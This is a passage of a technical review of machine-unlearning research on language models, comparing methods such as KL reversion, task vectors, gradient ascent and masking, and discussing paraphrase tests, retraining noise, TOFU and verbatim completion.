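Yang and Yeung used nine open models of up to 1.7 billion parameters, from the Qwen, SmolLM, Pythia, GPT-2 and OLMo families. They ran each model with five random seeds, which gave 45 combinations that they call cells. Each cell has its own trained model, retrained model and 16 or 20 unlearned candidates.

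### KL reversion: the base model as a target

A developer who adds facts to an existing model often still has the base model. KL reversion uses the base model's predictions as targets for the forgotten facts and the trained model's predictions as targets for everything else. It fine-tunes the trained model to minimise

(divergence from the base model on the forget set) + w · (divergence from the trained model on retained material),

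with w between 3 and 200 in the experiments.

This is target matching with almost no computation spent on prediction. The targets would be exactly right if training on the retained facts didn't affect the model's predictions about the forgotten ones. But the retrained model has learned four similar facts, which probably makes it slightly better at guessing how such sentences end. For unrelated facts, the difference should be small.

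Yang and Yeung also tested a task vector method, which subtracts an estimate of what the forgotten facts did to the weights. They trained another copy of the base model on the forgotten facts alone and computed

θ_unlearned = θ_trained − c · (θ_forget-only − θ_base).

If a weight is 0.30 in the base model, 0.34 after training on the forgotten facts alone and 0.37 in the trained model, then c = 1 gives 0.37 − 1 × (0.34 − 0.30) = 0.33. The other candidates came from gradient ascent and NPO, both with a retain term, and from a masking method that sets selected weights to zero.

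On wordings that appeared in training or unlearning, KL reversion and task vectors ended about 2 to 4 nats from the retrained model. Gradient ascent and NPO ended about 5 to 7 nats away at the same level of forgetting, even after a search over 32 settings. They pushed the loss on forgotten facts far above the retrained model's. Their retain term pushed the loss on retained facts towards zero, while the retrained model's was 2.4, so lowering a loss without a target can also move a model away from the retrained one.

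This comparison favours KL reversion because that method directly minimises a divergence on such wordings. A distance of 2 to 4 nats is also a loose match. By comparison, much longer fine-tuning towards a retrained model's real outputs brought the divergence close to zero in the Korean and arithmetic experiment.

### The facts survive in new wordings

Yang and Yeung then scored the forgotten facts in paraphrases that they had kept out of all training and unlearning. For comparison, they used 16 invented facts of the same kind, which no model had been taught. For each fact, they calculated how much the loss changed between the base model and the unlearned one.

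Suppose the loss on a forgotten fact falls from 9 to 6 nats and the loss on a never-taught fact falls from 9.5 to 9. Both may fall because the model has adapted to this kind of sentence. The extra 2.5-nat drop on the forgotten fact suggests that the model still contains some information about it.

Candidates that counted as adequate on the trained wordings had an average loss on forgotten facts in new wordings that was 2.82 nats below the never-taught level (confidence interval 2.48 to 3.16). That corresponds to about 17 times the never-taught probability of the right answer. A statistical test based on these comparisons rejected 77 to 87 per cent of the candidates from KL reversion, gradient ascent and NPO. KL reversion had done well on the trained wordings, but it failed this test about as often as the methods that overshoot.

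The test seems reliable when it rejects a model, which is the result that matters here. On a further set of wordings that Yang and Yeung used only once, it rejected the trained model in all 45 cells and accepted the retrained model in 44. Passing is weaker evidence, because the test checks only for remaining knowledge. Of the 322 candidates that passed, only 28 per cent were within 0.93 nats of the never-taught level.

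The test also needs enough never-taught facts for comparison. Four forgotten and four never-taught facts can be ranked in only 70 arrangements, so the p-value can't fall below 1/70. The correction for multiple tests requires a p-value of at most 1/320 in a cell with 16 candidates, or 1/400 in a cell with 20. With four never-taught facts, the test therefore couldn't reject any of the 820 candidates, however much they retained. With 16 never-taught facts there are 4,845 arrangements, and the test rejected 498 candidates.

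### How far apart two retrained models are

Yang and Yeung also measured retraining noise. They rebuilt the retrained model three times in one cell per family and compared the losses on new wordings of each forgotten fact. The 90th percentile of the gaps was 0.93 nats in the median family and ranged from 0.82 to 2.92, with Qwen the noisiest. Gaps of 0.93 and 2.92 nats change a probability by factors of about 2.5 and 18.

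This noise doesn't explain the 2.82 nats of remaining knowledge, because random differences largely cancel in an average over 948 measurements. But it does limit how closely a predicted target can match any one run. Even the best target, the average over runs, typically misses a single run by 1/√2 of the gap between two runs, so gaps of 0.93 and 2.92 nats imply errors of about 0.66 and 2.1 nats. These figures are rough because they rest on three runs in one cell per family.

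Yang and Yeung attribute the noise to low-precision arithmetic, which can give slightly different results on identical data. MAGIC avoids retraining noise by fixing every random choice in training. For models like these, the developer would have to make the arithmetic reproducible as well.

The noise also affects what counts as success. Yang and Yeung first required a loss of at most 0.5 nats on retained facts, with a similar limit on damage that remained after relearning. The trained model failed the first requirement in 41 of 45 cells, and the retrained model met all the criteria in only one. They therefore replaced the fixed limits with distances from the retrained model or from the trained model's own scores, using each family's noise as the tolerance. Of the 820 candidates, 38 then passed. Twenty-nine of these were Qwen models, which had the widest tolerance. Only four passed when every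 family had to meet the narrowest tolerance.

The work is a preprint by two researchers, and each cell had only four forgotten facts, so the exact percentages may not carry over to larger models or real documents. Output tests can also miss deliberate suppression. In 12 of 45 cells, models that still contained the facts but had their answers suppressed passed the full set of tests.

### Why matching carried over to new photographs but not to new wordings

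With image classifiers, oracle matching needed targets for only 4 per cent of the dataset to bring the model's outputs on most other retained photographs close to the retrained model's. KL reversion used targets for every forgotten fact, but the forgetting didn't carry over to other wordings of those facts.

Part of the difference comes from what the experiments measured. The KLoM scores for the forget set used the forgotten photographs themselves, all of which were in the fine-tuning mixture. The photographs outside the mixture were retained or validation photographs, and most of their outputs hardly had to change. The closest equivalent to a reworded fact would be a cropped or mirrored copy of a forgotten photograph, which those scores don't cover. The image results show that fine-tuning on a small sample can leave other outputs largely unchanged, but they are much weaker evidence about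 whether a large change on one input spreads to other versions of it.

Wrong targets are an unlikely explanation. The base model doesn't know the invented facts in any wording, so a model that imitated it in every wording wouldn't know them either. Yang and Yeung's masking method is informative here because it uses the same objective as KL reversion, with the same targets. It can only switch off selected weights in the feed-forward layers, while KL reversion can adjust every weight. Forgetting by masking did carry over to new wordings, although it damaged the retained facts. The results under the final criteria were:

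| Method | What it changes | Candidates that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | Sets selected feed-forward weights to zero | 16% |
| Task vector | Subtracts a direction from all weights | 4% |
| Gradient ascent, NPO | Any weight, to raise the loss on forgotten facts | 4% each |
| KL reversion | Any weight, to match the target outputs | 0% |

When the targets were identical, the outcome depended on which changes the method allowed. Plausibly, the trained model stores a fact in weights that many wordings share, and KL reversion finds a small adjustment that affects only the wordings in its loss. The masking comparison covers only the 25 cells whose models have the necessary kind of layer, and Yang and Yeung didn't trace where the facts were stored.

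Another possibility is that the fine-tuning contained too few wordings of each fact. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, tested this with invented biographies and an extended version of TOFU. They unlearned facts by gradient ascent or task vectors, then used unseen wordings to measure how fast knowledge of the facts to be forgotten and the facts to be kept declined. Their score is 0.5 when both decline at the same rate and rises towards 1 as forgetting becomes more selective. Unlearning with several new paraphrases instead of one raised the score in 13 of 16 comparisons and lowered it in one. The gains were at most 0.04 for gradient ascent and 0.10 for task vectors, and no score exceeded 0.72.

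More wordings therefore help, but they don't solve the problem for those methods. Wu and colleagues also found that unlearning was easier when a model had learned each fact in three phrasings rather than one, with equal or better scores in 44 of 48 comparisons. Yang and Yeung's models had already learned each fact in three phrasings, so memorisation of a single sentence can't explain their failure. Neither study fine-tuned a model towards a retrained model's real outputs in many wordings, which would be the most direct test.

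Real documents can mix facts to be forgotten with facts to be kept, which makes unlearning harder. When Wu and colleagues taught models paragraphs that combined both kinds of fact about the same person, most scores fell close to 0.5, meaning that unlearning removed both at a similar rate. Writing each fact as a separate sentence within the paragraph raised the scores by 0.09 to 0.14. A predicted target could help by specifying which details fine-tuning should preserve, but only if the two kinds of detail were predicted separately.

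Some rewordings also expose more than others. *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (2026) compared nine kinds of English paraphrase after unlearning with SimNPO, a variant of NPO. When questions rephrased with a modal verb, such as "can" or "might", were compared with other kinds, the model gave the correct answer a higher likelihood for the modal version in 67.6 per cent of cases. For questions with altered word order, the figure was 41.7 per cent. These relative rankings don't measure how much knowledge survived, but they suggest which wordings a developer should include in the fine-tuning or the test.

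Datamodels could in principle also predict the retrained model's output for paraphrases, but each paraphrase would add more logits to predict, and there are already too many to manage.

### TOFU: what a retrained model can guess

The invented facts were unrelated, but TOFU's invented authors resemble one another, which changes what a retrained model should output. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) built the TOFU benchmark from profiles that GPT-4 wrote from a set of predefined attributes, as Zhang and colleagues explain.

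Yang and Yeung used a published pair of Phi-1.5 models, one trained on all the authors and one retrained without a tenth of them. The retrained model's loss was only about 0.5 to 2 nats on the forgotten answers (probabilities of 0.61 to 0.14), compared with about 8 nats (0.0003) on the new questions that served as never-taught facts.

Yang and Yeung explain that the retrained model can infer much of a forgotten answer from the style of the retained ones. After training on 180 authors, it has learned how such answers are phrased and what kinds of detail they contain. Their test for remaining knowledge therefore did not work. It rejected all 16 unlearned candidates with each of three random seeds, because no realistic amount of forgetting could make the forgotten answers as unlikely as the answers to the comparison questions.

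The comparison questions were probably part of the problem. The retrained model had trained on neither the forgotten questions nor the new ones used for comparison, so the gap must come from differences between the questions. The forgotten questions follow the same pattern as the retained ones, and the new ones evidently fit it much less well. Questions about other authors that followed this pattern would probably have given a loss far closer to the retrained model's.

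Even so, the result shows why ignorance is the wrong target for unlearning. A developer who raised the loss on the forgotten authors to 8 nats would overshoot the retrained model by at least 6 nats. *Position* points out that several papers have used TOFU without its retrained model and counted any failure to reproduce the answers as successful forgetting. By that standard, a loss of 8 nats would look better than a loss of 2. The right loss depends on what the retained data imply about each fact, so a developer has to predict it.

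KL reversion still came within about 0.1 nats of the retrained model on TOFU's trained wordings, compared with 0.7 to 1.2 for gradient ascent and NPO. This gap is smaller than one might expect, since the base model had never learned TOFU's style. The score averages over the answers to 40 forgotten and 100 retained questions, and many of their tokens are ordinary words that any model predicts about equally well. The average could therefore be small even if the errors on names and dates are larger.

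### When the right loss can be worked out without retraining

Yang and Yeung also proved a theorem about choosing among unlearned models when no retrained model is available. They consider a selection rule that can use three kinds of measurement:

- each candidate's loss on the forgotten facts
- the trained model's losses on facts it was never taught
- how far each candidate ends up from the trained model on other text after relearning the forgotten facts

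A candidate is adequate if its outputs are close enough to the retrained model's and its loss on the forgotten facts is at least as high. The theorem states that some rule always picks an adequate candidate if and only if the retrained model's loss on the forgotten facts can be calculated from the measurements.

Suppose the forget set is a page that gives a woman's birthplace. In one case, no other page mentions it. In the other, a retained page gives her twin brother's birthplace, so a retrained model could still infer hers. If all the measurements are the same in both cases, any rule that relies on them must choose the same loss for both. But the right loss is high in the first case and low in the second, so the choice is wrong in at least one of them.

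The proof assumes that when two cases look identical but have different correct losses, no candidate is adequate in both. It also assumes that among the candidates that have forgotten enough, the one with the least damage after relearning is close to the retrained model. Yang and Yeung call both assumptions strong, and the example depends largely on the first. They add that the measurements are enough if forgotten facts behave like never-taught ones after retraining. That condition is reasonable for unrelated invented facts but false for TOFU.

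The theorem doesn't rule out predicted targets, because it covers rules that use only those measurements. Yang and Yeung exclude methods that can inspect the weights or use knowledge of how the model was trained, and data attribution uses that knowledge. A datamodel fitted to enough training runs could detect that the brother's page raises the probability of the woman's birthplace.

They also tried a simple prediction method of their own, which was to put the supporting evidence from the retained data in the base model's prompt and measure the model's loss on the forgotten fact. In the example, the developer would show the base model the brother's page and ask where his twin sister was born. If the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.3, the predicted loss after retraining is 1.2 nats.

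Yang and Yeung tested this method on invented facts that the retained data implied to five different degrees, with five seeds each and a retrained model for every case. They used the prediction to estimate how much unlearning should raise the loss. The estimate had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the true rise and an average error of 1.7 nats. The method can therefore distinguish facts that a retrained model could infer from those it couldn't, but in most families its error is larger than retraining noise. It also requires someone to find the relevant evidence, which was easy here because the researchers had planted it.

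### Texts that a retrained model still completes

A retrained model can sometimes reproduce a deleted text word for word. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025), trained language models of up to 2.8 billion parameters from scratch on 33.6 billion tokens of web text. They looked for 50-token passages whose second half a model reproduced exactly when prompted with the first half. The 1.6-billion-parameter model did this for 151,598 passages. They then deleted those passages from the training data and trained a new model from scratch.

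A model retrained with only exact copies of the listed passages removed still completed up to 40 per cent of them. A much stricter filter removed any stretch of text that shared five consecutive tokens with a listed passage. This discarded about 31 per cent of the training data, and the retrained model still completed about 1 per cent of the passages.

Liu and colleagues searched the training data for a random sample of the passages that the models still completed, and found near-duplicates of every one. Under the strict filter, the remaining completions were mostly predictable patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. They found no case of a model creatively reconstructing a text. Where near-duplicates remain in the training data, the correct target is therefore close to the trained model's output.

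Liu and colleagues warn that unlearning alone may not stop a model from producing a particular text. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* makes a similar point about retraining, which directly targets only information visible in the training examples. If a person's address is in a deleted record but can be worked out from two retained ones, a retrained model may still reveal it. Matching the retrained model is therefore the wrong goal for a developer who promised that the model would never give out the address.

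*Position* defends the retrained model because it gives a fixed standard once someone has listed the data to remove. Other goals require someone to decide how much the model must forget. For example, if a model has to forget that Paris is the capital of France, it is unclear whether it may still say that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France. The defence is persuasive for deletion requests, where a person can identify the records but can't reasonably demand that a model lose everything it could infer from other sources. It is much less useful to a publisher who wants a passage never to appear. The publisher could ask the developer to add near-duplicates to the forget set, or the developer could filter the model's outputs.

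### Training in stages

In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) call the retrained model an "ill-posed target" for methods that use only gradients on the forget set, such as gradient ascent and NPO. Their reason is that developers train language models in stages, and the order of the stages affects the result.

Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 14 billion parameters were fine-tuned on four datasets in sequence. The dataset to be forgotten, which taught the models to refuse unsafe requests, came first, second, third or last. After one epoch of gradient ascent on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the average log-probability of the refusals had fallen by 14.9 if the model had learned them first and by 2.9 if it had learned them last. Across the experiments, the effect of unlearning on a test of school mathematics varied by more than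 20 percentage points depending on the order.

These results are a problem more for gradient ascent than for the retrained model. Yu and colleagues varied only the position of the forgotten dataset, so leaving it out always gives the same three stages in the same order. The same retraining procedure is therefore the right reference for all four starting models. Gradient ascent affects the four models differently because its objective doesn't refer to that reference.

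Yu and colleagues explicitly exclude methods that use retained data, which include oracle matching and datamodel matching. Their proof for linear models also suggests why matching should be less sensitive to the order of training. At every step, gradient ascent multiplies the difference between two starting models by a factor above 1 in each direction that the forgotten inputs cover. Matching towards a common target multiplies it by a factor below 1 if the step size is small enough. With factors of 1.1 and 0.9, the difference after twenty steps is 6.7 times its original size under ascent and 0.12 times under matching. Neither method changes the difference in directions that no fine-tuning input covers.
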